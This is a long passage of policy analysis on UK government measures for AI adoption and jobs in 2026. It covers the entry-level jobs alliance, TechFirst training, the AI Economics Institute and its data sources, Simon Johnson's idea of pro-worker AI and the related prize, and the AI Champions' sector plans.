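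Involving workers might plausibly help because managers who simply order staff to use AI tools may never learn what is putting them off. *AI Adoption Plan* (Gallagher, 2026) describes Fuzzy Labs, a Manchester AI consultancy whose own engineers were not using AI tools much because they worried about the quality of the results, relying on the tools too much and losing their skills. Managers accepted that these concerns were reasonable and gave staff protected time to experiment. The firm now uses AI coding assistants routinely, and people still review their output.

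Fuzzy Labs had an easy case because its engineers had no obvious reason to think they would lose their jobs to the tools. Staff who do fear this may keep their best ideas for using AI to themselves. An employer would then need to offer something in return for them, such as a promise of retraining or no compulsory redundancies. Staff can also use consultation to persuade managers to drop a tool. That lowers the number of firms using AI, but it saves money if the tool was poor.

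### Public worry about jobs

Kendall told the summit that a clear majority of the public expected AI to reduce jobs more than it would create or improve them. She said only one young person in ten believed that society would share the benefits fairly. She did not name the polls, so the wording of their questions is hard to check. In a 2025 poll for the TUC, about half of adults said they were worried about what AI would mean for their own job. That question was more direct, and the figure was lower than the "clear majority" who are pessimistic about jobs in general.

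*AI and Early Careers* (2026), by the graduate careers service Prospects and the Institute of Student Employers, found that curiosity and anxiety were young people's most common reactions to AI when they thought about their early careers. Many were at least considering a change of plans because of AI. This could do harm even if their fears prove wrong, for example if good students avoid computing because they expect no jobs in it.

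Kendall argued that people who fear for their jobs will be more reluctant to adopt AI. That is plausible, but opinion polls are poor evidence for it, because someone can believe that AI will destroy jobs and still use it every day, perhaps for fear of falling behind. In DSIT's survey, far more firms said they had found no use for AI than cited ethical concerns, which include job losses. Public worry is a good reason to protect workers whether or not it slows adoption.

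### Whether AI is reducing entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting young workers comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University first published in August 2025, uses records of millions of workers held by ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compares occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with those in which AI can do few.

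The 2025 paper "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" found that employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones since generative AI came into wide use. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The 13% is a relative figure, not the share of jobs lost. It could arise, for example, if junior jobs fell by 6% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 8% in the least exposed ones.

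The researchers allowed for anything that affected all of a company's workers at once, such as falling sales. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the companies employing these young people were doing badly. Another possible explanation is the cutbacks at technology companies, which hired too many people during the pandemic and then had to shrink when interest rates rose. Juniors were perhaps the easiest to do without. But the pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computing jobs, which makes AI a more likely cause. The first version of the paper used records up to mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the effect may now be larger.

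The British figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Gallagher reports that the number of 16 to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024, but adds that there is no conclusive evidence that AI was the cause. The figure comes from a household survey with falling response rates, and estimates for a group as small as young programmers can swing widely from year to year. It would also be surprising if the AI tools of 2024, which needed much more supervision than those of 2026, had caused such a large fall in one year.

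Employers themselves do blame AI for some of the cuts. The Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University, used a survey of 1,001 senior business leaders that the polling company Survation carried out in May 2026. More than a third had cut entry-level jobs, according to Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*. Large employers differed sharply from small ones:

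| | Large employers | Small employers |
|---|---|---|
| Had reduced entry-level roles in the last year | 46% | 24% |
| Said AI or automation had reduced such roles | 60% | 24% |

Survation's figures appear to show more large employers blaming AI for cuts (60%) than making any (46%). The question about AI may have covered a longer period, or Survation may have put it only to employers that had made cuts. If only those employers were asked, about 28% of all large employers (60% of 46%) and 6% of small ones would be blaming AI. Anyone quoting the 60% should check which explanation is right.

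The gap between large and small employers is what one would expect if AI were having some effect, because large firms use it more. But large firms also have more entry-level jobs to cut, and managers may attribute cuts to new technology when they were really made to save money. The Work Foundation's *First steps* says that AI has so far had only a limited impact on employment and that weak hiring should not be blamed entirely on AI.

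Ministers published a data snapshot on AI and jobs at the time of the summit. techUK concluded from it that there was not yet causal evidence of AI affecting entry-level hiring at scale. This does not mean that AI has no effect, and Britain is badly placed to find causal evidence. The tax authority's payroll records cover nearly every employee but do not include occupations, so researchers cannot use them alone to repeat the Stanford comparison.

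These three sources can therefore all be right. The Stanford researchers measured a gap between groups of American workers, the British business leaders gave their opinion of why jobs had gone, and techUK asked for proof of a cause across the whole British labour market. An effect confined to junior programmers and customer service staff could show up clearly in the Stanford data, influence the business leaders' opinions and be too small to detect in the labour market as a whole.

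Hiring in Britain is also weak for reasons other than AI. In April 2025 the government raised employers' National Insurance, a tax on wages, and increased the minimum wage for 18 to 20-year-olds by 16%. Both made inexperienced workers more expensive, including in shops and pubs, where AI does little of the work. In *'AI is not killing all these jobs'*, Koopman (2026) reports that LinkedIn's UK head thinks AI is not the main cause, although LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, sells AI and has an interest in that conclusion. Most employers in the Prospects research expected entry-level hiring to stay stable for the next three years, with no major automation by AI.

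AI is probably reducing recruitment for some junior jobs, above all in software and at large companies, but nobody has shown that it explains much of Britain's wider youth employment problem. Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026) reported in November that the latest official estimate of 16 to 24-year-olds outside education, employment and training was 959,000, down from 981,000 in the previous estimate. Many of these young people would struggle to find work even if AI did not exist.

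### The Early Careers Jobs Alliance

The idea for the Alliance came from Gallagher's adoption plan for the digital and technologies sector, which employs 1.33 million people. Gallagher wanted employers to "redesign, not retreat from," early-career jobs. They would commit to reviewing how AI was changing their work, protecting time for structured learning and trying out new kinds of junior role. The Alliance would then publish job descriptions and other materials that any firm could use.

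Her example is Autotrader, the online car marketplace. Its graduates spend two years on a programme that teaches the engineering basics they need to use AI tools well, along with communication and teamwork. Apprentices now spend longer in a classroom and work through difficult tasks in a controlled setting before they touch live systems. Trainees made up about 10% of the company's engineering team in 2026, its largest intake so far.

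Autotrader's approach also shows why other firms may hesitate. Junior programmers used to learn by doing simple tasks that the company needed anyway, which covered part of the cost of training them. If AI does those tasks, the company has to pay for practice that produces little of immediate use, and a competitor can then hire the trained engineer. Each firm would benefit from a supply of experienced staff but would rather someone else trained them. This is a good reason for employers to act together, but an alliance without binding commitments cannot stop some members from leaving the cost to the rest.

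The government widened Gallagher's proposal and put £20 million behind it. The Alliance will bring together employers, unions, training providers, researchers and young people. techUK has joined, but the government does not appear to have published a full list of members. techUK describes four activities:

- studying, task by task, how AI is changing entry-level work, with young people taking part in the research
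- drawing up models for how teams could divide work between people and AI
- defining what a good junior role should offer and where it should lead
- running pilots in which employers and unions test new job designs

The last of these could produce the most useful evidence, and probably accounts for much of the cost. It may be difficult to organise, since unions have few members in much of the technology industry. A company like BT, which has long recognised unions, could host a pilot far more easily than a software start-up, so start-ups might learn little from the results.

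The Alliance will begin with digital and technology firms because they are the most exposed to AI. The UK government announced plans to extend the work to all eight Industrial Strategy sectors, but in its interim response to the champions it said it would do so "if successful", without saying how it would measure success, and suggested professional and business services as a candidate.

An initial report was due in autumn 2026, pilots later in the year and a final report in summer 2027. In September, Baroness Sherlock, a work and pensions minister, told the Lords that the government had established the Alliance (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026). As of early December, the Alliance does not appear to have published its initial report or announced a pilot. If the pilots start in early 2027, they will have only a few months to run before the final report, which is too little time to learn whether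 a redesigned job leads to a career.

The government has already made a major decision without the report. On 21 October it published the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan* (2026), which covers the Alliance's first sector. Ministers had said the Alliance would provide evidence for such plans. The department expects employers will need to fill around 800,000 digital and technology roles over the next decade, and wants about 200,000 genuine entry-level jobs in that time.

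It is unclear how firm that number is. In the plan's summary, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport says that government and employers "commit" to around 20,000 jobs a year. Its press release of the same day, *10,000 young people to get foot in the door* (2026), describes the 20,000 as an aim and calls on more employers to join in. The number also needs a baseline, because if employers already fill 20,000 such jobs a year, they could meet the target without creating any more.

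### Training for pupils and school leavers

TechFirst, a technology training programme funded separately from the £200 million, starts with much younger people than the Alliance does. Its schools programme offers 11 to 18-year-olds workshops, careers talks, clubs, competitions and an online computer science course. The government wants it to reach 1 million pupils, including 400,000 from the most disadvantaged schools.

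The 400,000 figure is a target. The UK government explained that the organisations running the programme in each region have agreed to reach about 800,000 pupils by 2029, at least half of them from the most disadvantaged schools. The remaining 200,000 of the million are pupils already reached and those expected to take part in online activities and a girls' competition. Sherlock gave a different impression in September when she told the Lords that the government was already "supporting over 400,000 young people" in obtaining TechFirst AI training.

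In October, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which now runs TechFirst, opened the programme to all secondary schools and brought its target of reaching 1 million pupils forward by a year, to 2028. TechFirst reached just over 100,000 pupils in its first year. To meet the target by the end of 2028, it needs to reach about 30,000 a month, more than three times its earlier pace. Opening the programme to every school makes that possible, but short events are the easiest way to raise the count, and a pupil who attends one careers talk may count the same as one who spends a year in a coding club.

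Work experience is scarcer. The department announced 10,000 new placements over three years, backed by Microsoft, Cisco, IBM and other employers. However, EconoTimes' *UK TechFirst Partners Pledge More Than 10,000 Youth Opportunities* (2026) points out that the total in the Jobs Plan combines work experience with learning, without a breakdown. Even if all 10,000 were placements, there would be only one for every hundred pupils in the programme. They could still be valuable to those who get them, since 62% of employers in the Work Foundation survey prioritised work experience when filling entry-level jobs.

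The Spärck AI Scholarships, by contrast, spend a lot on very few people. The UK government set up the scheme for up to 100 master's students in AI and related subjects at nine universities. The table compares the cost per person of the scheme's June expansion with that of two parts of TechFirst, using the sums the government announced for each.

| Programme | Public money | People it aims to help | Cost for each |
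|---|---|---|---|
| TechFirst in secondary schools | £24m | 1 million pupils | £24 |
| TechLocal, the part of TechFirst that supports local technology jobs | £27m | Up to 1,000 jobs filled or created | At least £27,000 |
| Spärck expansion | £4m | Up to 50 placements | At least £80,000 |

The last two figures are upper estimates of the cost of a job or placement, because TechLocal also funds courses and traineeships, and the UK government says the Spärck money may instead help scholars start their own businesses. Even so, £80,000 is more than most employers would pay a new graduate for a year. The companies offering placements include HSBC, BT and National Grid, which could afford to fund their own. The money would make more difference at the start-ups that also take part. Students good enough to win a Spärck scholarship are also among those least likely to need help finding a first job.

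Two pilots are for young people who need more help. The summer bootcamps in Lancashire and Greater Manchester lead to a paid apprenticeship at Level 3, equivalent to A-levels, with employers such as JD Sports and BAE Systems. Kendall told the summit that the bootcamps would go nationwide in 2027, but the UK government made this conditional on the pilot's success. The second pilot is due to start in the North East in early 2027. It will offer at least six months of employment and AI training, with companies including Sage, Accenture and Microsoft, to 18 to 24-year-olds who are out of work. Ministers did not say how many places either pilot would have.

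The North East pilot is part of the Jobs Guarantee, which pays for temporary jobs for young people on benefits. Lancaster University reports that the government expects the scheme to support more than 90,000 people over three years. The TUC wants 225,000 places over the same period, according to EconoTimes' *TUC Urges Jobs Guarantee Expansion as UK NEET Count Stands at 981,000* (2026). A guaranteed job helps a young person whatever the reason for weak hiring, so ministers can act before economists agree on how much of it AI has caused. However, employers may use subsidised workers to fill jobs they would have paid for themselves. The Alliance's pilots will face the same problem if the £20 million pays for junior roles that companies already intended to keep.

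## The AI Economics Institute and the prize for pro-worker AI

The dispute over entry-level jobs is hard to settle partly because nobody in Britain has the right data. Ministers set up the AI Economics Institute to gather it. Simon Johnson chairs both the Institute and the panel that judges the prize for employers whose use of AI helps their workers.

### What the Institute is

The Treasury and DSIT founded the Institute together. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), its job is to find out how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth, and whether the gains reach every region, income group and generation. The Institute is meant to give departments better evidence for their decisions, but does not set policy itself.

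Ministers modelled the AI Economics Institute on the AI Security Institute, which recruits specialists from outside the civil service and is free to work quickly. Outside economists and analysts will work alongside civil servants, under a director and a chief economist who report to Johnson. The Institute absorbed DSIT's Future of Work Unit, with its research programme and contacts among unions and employers.

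The AI Economics Institute can organise studies in individual workplaces, and its plans allow for them. But it cannot run an experiment on the whole British economy in the way that the AI Security Institute can test a new model. To study AI's effects across the economy, it depends on records held by companies and other public bodies.

Being inside government should help the institute get those records. But the UK government has promised to publish only "selected analysis", so ministers could withhold awkward findings. They could remove any suspicion of this by agreeing to publish every finished study, without the confidential details.

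### Evidence and scenarios

The Institute's two functions are to build evidence about what AI is doing now and to develop models and scenarios of what it might do later, according to the UK government's prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026).

One of the priority research questions is how AI affects workers, including their tasks, wages and moves between jobs. Suppose an insurer starts using AI to process claims. Researchers would want to know what had happened a year later to the 200 people who used to do that work. Some might be handling harder cases for more money, and others might have left for worse-paid jobs. The insurer's total headcount would not show this, because the insurer could have replaced 50 claims handlers with 50 engineers.

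Researchers could use the tax authority's payroll records to follow each person from one employer to the next, but the records do not include occupations or show which employers use AI. The Institute plans to explore what data it can get from the tax authority and the ONS, and whether it can link public records to private ones. LinkedIn might supply some of the missing job titles, since its data-sharing partnership with the Future of Work Unit now passes to the Institute, but it covers office workers much better than warehouse staff or carers.

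One priority for the modellers is to work out how effects on individual firms and workers add up across the economy, and how far the answer depends on their assumptions. For example, if AI lets every bookkeeper do 25% more work and the amount of bookkeeping stays the same, 80 people can do the work of 100. But bookkeeping should also become cheaper, and customers may buy more of it.

| Growth in demand for bookkeeping | Bookkeepers needed for every 100 before |
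|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| 10% | 88 |
| 25% | 100 |
| 40% | 112 |

The technology is the same in every row, but an economist who assumes demand will grow by 10% forecasts job losses, while one who assumes 40% forecasts new jobs. The UK government says existing models tend to rely on untested assumptions of this kind. Evidence on how customers respond to lower prices would narrow the range of forecasts, which is a good reason to have one body do both kinds of work.

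Adding up the results from individual firms can also mislead. A firm that uses AI well might win customers from its rivals and hire 10 people, while the rivals cut 15. Researchers who studied only the successful firm would conclude that AI creates jobs, although the industry had lost five jobs overall.

Forecasts for whole economies differ widely. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), an article from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, cites scenarios by the AI company Anthropic in which annual growth ranges from 2.4% to 15.4%, with 12% unemployment in the fastest-growth scenario. The article criticises economists for mostly studying how far AI could raise productivity and rarely asking what people would want the extra output for. This criticism also applies to the Institute, which plans to test assumptions about demand but has no priority question about which new products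 or services people need.

### Why it wants new data

Most current estimates of AI's economic impact measure exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, rather than what employers do with it. The two can differ widely, as in these three invented firms, which each started with ten workers.

| Firm | Working time spent on tasks AI could do | Share of the firm's work that AI now does | Workers a year later |
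|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm that bars AI from client files | 60% | 0% | 10 |
| Law firm that drafts documents with AI and takes on more clients | 60% | 30% | 11 |
| Warehouse that automates its scheduling and stock records | 20% | 20% | 8 |

Both law firms score three times as high as the warehouse on exposure, yet only the warehouse has cut jobs. Exposure helps researchers decide where to look for effects, but it cannot show whether they have happened. Even the Stanford study of young American workers compared occupations by exposure and did not record which employers were using AI.

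### What companies agreed to share

The Institute's main source of information from employers is the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026). Ministers spoke of more than 30 companies, and the agreement lists 37 signatories, including BT, HSBC, Rolls-Royce and two business associations.

The signatories agreed to share aggregated data rather than records about individual workers. The data may cover what they use AI for, how they support their staff and how they are redesigning their processes. The law firm CMS says the government also wants to know about changes in roles, skills, employment levels and job quality. The signatories promised to meet again after six months, around 8 December 2026, to review progress.

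The agreement is voluntary. The UK government says firms "remain in control of what they choose to provide" and does not expect them to share sensitive or proprietary information. The agreement also sets no common list of questions, so if one bank reports hours saved and another reports staff trained, the Institute cannot compare the two figures.

A greater problem is that the companies chose to take part. Suppose 200 large firms use AI, and half have created jobs with it while the other half have cut them. If 30% of the job creators share data but only 10% of the job cutters do, the Institute will receive data from 30 creators and 10 cutters. It will find that 75% of firms created jobs, when the true figure is 50%. Signing up more firms at the same rates would not correct the error.

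The list of signatories shows signs of this problem. At least a dozen, including Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and Multiverse, sell software, cloud computing or AI training, so they have a commercial interest in good news about AI. No supermarket, housebuilder, hotel chain or care company has signed. Firms can also leave out their failures, such as a chatbot that customers hated.

The information could still help show how companies reorganise work around AI, which a short survey question cannot capture. But it is unsuitable for estimating how many British jobs AI has created or destroyed. For that, the Institute needs to ask a random sample of employers the same questions, including how many junior staff they hired and which tools they abandoned. The ONS can legally require businesses to answer some of its surveys, so it could reach firms that would not volunteer.

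In a separate joint statement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to "close collaboration" with the government. According to the UK government, they will share insights about AI use in the UK, building on data and analysis they already publish. The government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June 2026. The statement does not list any data the companies must provide.

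The four AI companies' data could fill a gap in DSIT's survey, which missed staff who use AI without their employer's knowledge. An AI company can see that people use its chatbot to draft contracts, but not whether a law firm then hired fewer trainees. Each company also sees only its own customers. To measure the effect on hiring, the Institute would have to combine figures from all four and compare them with employment records, and the statement does not guarantee that it can.

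### Money and foreign partners since June

Healey announced in August that the Institute would open up to other G7 countries, and he confirmed the plan at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina. HM Treasury said the cooperation would focus on sharing information and evidence "where it is in our interest".

Comparing the seven countries could be useful because their firms can buy much the same AI tools but face different taxes, employment laws and training systems. If junior programming jobs fell in all seven at once, Britain's higher National Insurance could not be the main explanation, whereas a fall only in Britain would make AI a less likely cause. For the comparison to work, the governments would have to define AI use and entry-level jobs in the same way.

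Much of the £10 million a year for work on AI and jobs in Healey's October package will presumably go to the Institute, since the purpose HM Treasury gives for the money closely matches the Institute's remit. If a researcher costs, say, £100,000 a year including overheads, £10 million would employ 60 of them and leave £4 million for data and outside studies, which is enough for a serious research programme. By comparison, the AI Security Institute received an extra £120 million in the same package.

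The Institute appears to have made public mostly its plans so far. The Treasury cited no findings from it in August, when it was less than three months old. The review with the 37 signatories would be a good time to publish some, even if only a list of what each company had supplied.

### What Johnson means by pro-worker AI

Johnson is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. He won his Nobel Prize for work on how institutions affect prosperity. The government had already made him an AI ambassador in December 2025, with a particular interest in spreading the benefits of AI, according to PropertyCasualty360's *AI threatens jobs with dignity, says Nobel-winning economist* (2026).

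His idea of pro-worker AI is stricter than the phrase suggests. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define it in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change.

| Kind of change | What it does | What it means for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes people better at tasks they already do | They gain if demand grows enough, as with the bookkeepers |
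| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at tasks machines already do | Any gain is indirect, for example through more work around the machines |
| Automating | Gives machines tasks that people did | Their skills in those tasks lose value |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less experienced people do work that needed an expert | Beginners gain, but experts become easier to replace |
| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new human expertise | Demand for skilled people rises |

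They argue that only the last of these is pro-worker in every case. A tool that helps someone write reports faster may be good for that person, but it is not automatically pro-worker.

Their main example is aircraft maintenance, which employed 161,000 mechanics and technicians in the United States in 2024, at a median wage of $79,000. They imagine an AI system with cameras and heat sensors that tells an untrained person which part to inspect and which screw to turn. An airline using it would no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training and experience. Another version might also get the plane back in the air, but it would make a mechanic's knowledge more valuable. A trained mechanic uploads photographs and test results, and the AI suggests what to check next. It also creates realistic faults for practice, as a flight simulator does for pilots.

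Acemoglu and colleagues say the market will produce too little AI that extends workers' expertise, because companies see a better return from automating it and past choices make it costly to change direction. They also blame an ideology among AI researchers, whose highest goal is machines that exceed all human abilities. The nine policies the economists consider include grants, stronger worker voice and changes to the tax system. BridgeAI and Kendall's appeal to employers resemble the first two, but the June package has nothing on tax.

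Johnson was blunter in a *Financial Times* interview two weeks after the summit. The headline quoted him as saying "Nobody needs as many white-collar workers as they used to", according to MIT's *Simon Johnson* (2026), which dates the interview to 22 June. MIT News names the interviewers as Delphine Strauss and Sam Fleming.

Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI to replace white-collar* summarises the interview, in which Johnson warned that too many companies were using AI to cut staff instead of developing new kinds of work. He worried less about mass unemployment than about a shock to people whose skills become obsolete, above all young people and those on lower-middle incomes, while people with AI expertise pull further ahead. But he thought Britain had the right workforce to discover how AI could create new tasks.

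In an interview a month later, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem* (Wong, 2026), he called it the likely "default" that people in routine jobs will be replaced, including compliance staff and bank employees who prepare statements. His interviews are about what employers will probably do with AI if nobody changes their incentives. They are consistent with his paper's argument that AI will often work better as a partner than as a replacement, because the paper is about what AI could do for workers.

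### Objections to the idea

One objection is that an AI system good enough to advise an expert will soon be good enough to replace one. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that automation has to be almost flawless, whereas a tool that only advises can be useful despite its mistakes. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor without diagnosing the patient. This answer is fair for surgery or aircraft repair, but weaker for work where mistakes do little harm, such as answering routine customer emails, and it becomes weaker as AI grows more reliable. Employers can also cut jobs without replacing every expert, since one expert checking the AI's work may be able to do the job of five.

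Other economists doubt that workers need governments to steer the technology. The Economist's *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong* argues that AI will widen what employees can do and so raise their value to employers. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) gives the example of the blogger's own job, running an economics journal since the late 1980s. The internet changed many of the job's tasks without removing the job. The blogger no longer had to walk to the library to look up a cited article, and so checked many more of them.

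Economists are divided on the overall effect. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar reports the views of 15 economists, including his own. All expected AI to raise productivity, but five, including Acemoglu, expected it to reduce the number of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected an increase. The group is too small to represent the profession. Even if the majority is right, Johnson could still be right too, because the total number of jobs can stay the same while many claims handlers lose theirs and never earn as much again.

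In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil traces the disagreement to two questions: when AI will be able to do many work tasks reliably, and how many new jobs the economy will create. Nobody can yet answer either with confidence, so Tawil recommends better data and trials of training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. The Institute could help with the data, but the June package contains no wage insurance.

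The concept is also hard to apply, because a tool's design doesn't always show whether it will help workers. An airline could buy the AI adviser for its skilled mechanics, find that each now services twice as many planes, and dismiss half the mechanics. A policy of backing pro-worker tools could therefore fail even if officials chose the tools well. It would be safer to judge employers by what happens to pay, skills and hiring after they adopt AI.

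Protecting expertise is also not always good for everyone else. If AI let nurses safely do work that now requires a doctor, some doctors might lose out, but patients would wait less. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation can bring large benefits, such as making it easy for people with diabetes to measure their own blood glucose. They want more pro-worker AI but do not propose to stop the other kinds.

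### The prize

The Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize is meant to find employers who already use AI in the way Johnson recommends. The UK government's *Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize* says entries could involve AI that:

- increases productivity
- gives workers new capabilities
- creates new roles or jobs
- creates products or services that increase demand for human expertise
- gives staff a central part in deciding how the organisation uses AI

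The nomination form also asked for evidence of the benefits to workers and an account of how the organisation had involved them. Businesses, charities and public bodies could enter if they had at least five employees in the UK and used AI themselves rather than only developing it. Workers, unions and investors could nominate an employer too, according to ICAEW's *Prize to recognise worker-focused AI adoption to continue despite government changes* (2026).

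Johnson's fellow judges are Mike Clancy of Prospect and Milena Mondini, chief executive of the insurer Admiral. The judges will shortlist 50 organisations and then choose three winners. The government will publish the shortlist. There seems to be no prize money. Two business school professors, Youngjin Yoo (London School of Economics) and David Shrier (Imperial College London), will write detailed case studies of the winners, which universities around the world will be able to use in teaching for free. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity that also supported Johnson's paper, is paying for this work.

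The criteria are looser than Johnson's definition because they include higher productivity, which a firm can achieve by automating jobs away. Suppose a company of 100 people uses AI to improve the work of 80 and does not replace the other 20 when they leave. It could truthfully report that every remaining employee had benefited and that it had made nobody redundant. The judges would notice the lost jobs only if they asked how many people the company employed and recruited before and after it introduced AI.

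The case studies could do more for AI adoption than the award itself, because they could give firms that have found no use for AI an example to copy. Three studies cannot cover many industries, so the government should also publish a page or two on each of the 50 shortlisted organisations, including what the AI cost and what went wrong. These accounts still would not show how common success is, because the judges will have picked the employers for their success.

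When DSIT was broken up, the prize and its team moved to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The government extended the deadline for nominations from 30 September to 7 October 2026. By late November it had not announced the shortlist or given a date for naming the winners.

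## Sector plans, the legal services trial and AI assurance

On 8 June 2026 the government published plans by six of the AI Champions, whose task was to work out what would help firms in their sectors. The plans cover advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, digital and technologies, life sciences, and professional and business services. The champions wrote them independently, and ministers did not adopt them as government strategy, so nobody is obliged to carry out the plans' recommendations.

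### Factories for others to copy

Chris Dungey, the champion for advanced manufacturing, is chief technology officer of the High Value Manufacturing Catapult, which helps manufacturers develop and test new technology. The Catapult (2026) reported that three-quarters of manufacturers had tried AI in a pilot but most had struggled to go further. That share looks high compared with the one in six firms across the economy in DSIT's 2025 survey, but the sample may have included larger manufacturers or those keener on AI.

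The problem Dungey describes is plausible whatever the exact figure. If software wrongly estimates the wear on a machine, it can stop a production line or injure someone, whereas a bad email drafted by a chatbot wastes a few minutes. Factory AI also has to work with old equipment every day. Manufacturers therefore want stronger evidence before moving from a trial to permanent use.

Dungey's plan would take firms through three stages, called Scan, Pilot and Scale. Suppose a company of 60 people makes pump parts and loses several days' production a year when a cutting machine breaks down.

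1. In the Scan stage, the company goes to a national "front door" for advice. Advisers help it choose a problem worth solving, check whether its machines record usable data and draw up a business case.
2. In the Pilot stage, it tries software that predicts breakdowns, in realistic conditions at a regional test site. Government and industry share the cost.
3. In the Scale stage, it extends the software to the rest of the factory. A fast-track scheme for SMEs offers standard products that other factories have already proved, so the company does not have to pay for a system of its own.

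The Scale stage also includes "lighthouse" factories, which are leading sites that use AI throughout production and share evidence of its costs, results and lessons. Dungey wants them to work with their suppliers. This is sensible, because even a manufacturer unwilling to teach its competitors gains if its suppliers become more reliable.

A lighthouse may still be a poor model for a small supplier, because a car plant with its own data engineers can solve problems that the pump company could not. The fast-track scheme would therefore probably do more to increase the number of manufacturers using AI, while the lighthouses are better suited to showing what deep adoption looks like.

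Dungey gives no budget and no number of lighthouses. Public money would come in phases, and each new phase would depend on evidence of productivity gains, effects on workers and investment by industry. BridgeAI's grants could pay for some of the pilots. The Catapult estimates that factory AI could eventually add £5 billion to £6 billion a year to the economy. That is 2.5% of the sector's £234 billion output, so the estimate appears to assume that the average gain applies to all of manufacturing. The Catapult would also help deliver the plan, which gives it an interest in a high figure.

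### A security check and a forecasting tool for small firms

Shaheen Sayed is the champion for professional and business services, which include law, accountancy and consulting. Sayed reports that 43% of firms in the sector used AI in December 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Staff often use AI outside their employer's systems and finish the same work faster, while the firm changes little.

Sayed plans two tools that SMEs would get through five regional hubs. One, the AI Security Health Check, is a short questionnaire for firms just starting with AI, which would identify the main risks and suggest next steps. Sayed does not list the questions, but an accountancy firm might have to say whether staff can paste clients' tax records into a public chatbot. The check would be useful even to firms whose managers think they have not adopted AI, because they may discover that their staff already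 use it.

The Digital Twin Tool would let a firm estimate how AI would affect its productivity, staff and finances before spending any money on it. In engineering, a digital twin is a computer model of a real object, such as a jet engine. Here it would be a model of the firm. Suppose ten accountants each save three hours a week over 46 working weeks, a total of 1,380 hours. Their firm charges £80 an hour and spends £20,000 a year on software, training and checking. If it billed clients for all the saved hours, it would gain £90,400 a year after those expenses.

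| Share of saved hours the firm fills with new paid work | Extra income | Gain or loss after costs |
|---|---|---|
| All | £110,400 | £90,400 gain |
| A quarter | £27,600 | £7,600 gain |
| None | £0 | £20,000 loss |

The AI performs equally well in each case. The result depends on whether the firm can find more clients, and the owner's estimate of that may be more accurate than any model's. The tool would be most useful if it required owners to enter their own estimate and showed how low it could go before the firm lost money. In this example, the firm breaks even if it fills about 18% of the hours. A tool that assumed firms would fill all of them could show a profit for a firm that would lose money.

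Neither tool addresses the cultural barrier, which Sayed considers the most important. Professionals sell their expertise, so AI can feel like a threat to their identity, and more than half of employees in the sector fear that it will replace them. Seventy percent of firms report limited progress in redesigning how they work. Sayed's only company case study comes from outside the sector. It describes a chatbot that Vodafone introduced for customers of its VOXI mobile brand, with an easy transfer to a human agent. A law firm or an accountant that had redesigned its work would have been more persuasive.

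### One proposal from each of the other plans

The table draws on the UK government's *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026), a set of summaries, and on the full plans and interim response.

| Sector and champion | Proposal | How the government responded in June |
|---|---|---|
| Clean energy, Lucy Yu | Run electricity networks using the probability of different outcomes, such as an overloaded line (an idea under review, not yet a recommendation) | Promised a reply in a wider strategy by the end of 2026 |
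| Creative industries, Sally Davies | Give small firms vouchers for legal, technical or commercial advice | Did not mention the vouchers |
| Digital and technologies, Katie Gallagher | Build a library of AI uses that have worked | Welcomed techUK's agreement to help |
| Life sciences, Dave Hallett | Let approved researchers run AI models on NHS data inside secure systems, so that the data never leaves | Described the idea but did not commit to it |

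Davies's vouchers would cost little and meet a need. Some clients of creative firms encourage AI use, while others forbid it in their contracts. An hour of legal advice may therefore help a small animation studio more than a software discount would.

Gallagher found that some digital firms had built AI into many parts of the business while others were still trying single tools. A library could help the second group, especially if it recorded failures. Davies gives a good example of the detail the library would need. Revolution Software used AI to sharpen the graphics of *Broken Sword*, a 1996 game. The AI could not draw heads or hands correctly, so the developers used it only where it worked and corrected the frames manually.

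### What the government accepted

The government attached a sum to only one of the champions' proposals, Gallagher's Early Careers Jobs Alliance. It also supported Sayed's plan to bring regulators and professional firms together. It expected the package's £200 million to help deliver "leading proposals" from the plans, but did not say which ones. In the foreword to the interim response, Kendall promised only to "carefully consider them all".

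The UK government promised to meet the champions every quarter for the rest of their terms, to track progress and expand the best pilots. It did not promise to publish the outcomes or set a date for a final response, so it is hard for a manufacturer to know whether to wait for the front door or look for help elsewhere. A one-page list marking each proposal as accepted, rejected or undecided would solve the problem at almost no cost.

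techUK has formed an AI Adoption Coalition with seven other industry bodies, including Make UK for manufacturers and TheCityUK for finance, and intends to hold ministers to their promises. But many of the recommendations are addressed to industry as well as government, so the coalition's members will have to carry out some of them.

### Two missing plans and a correction

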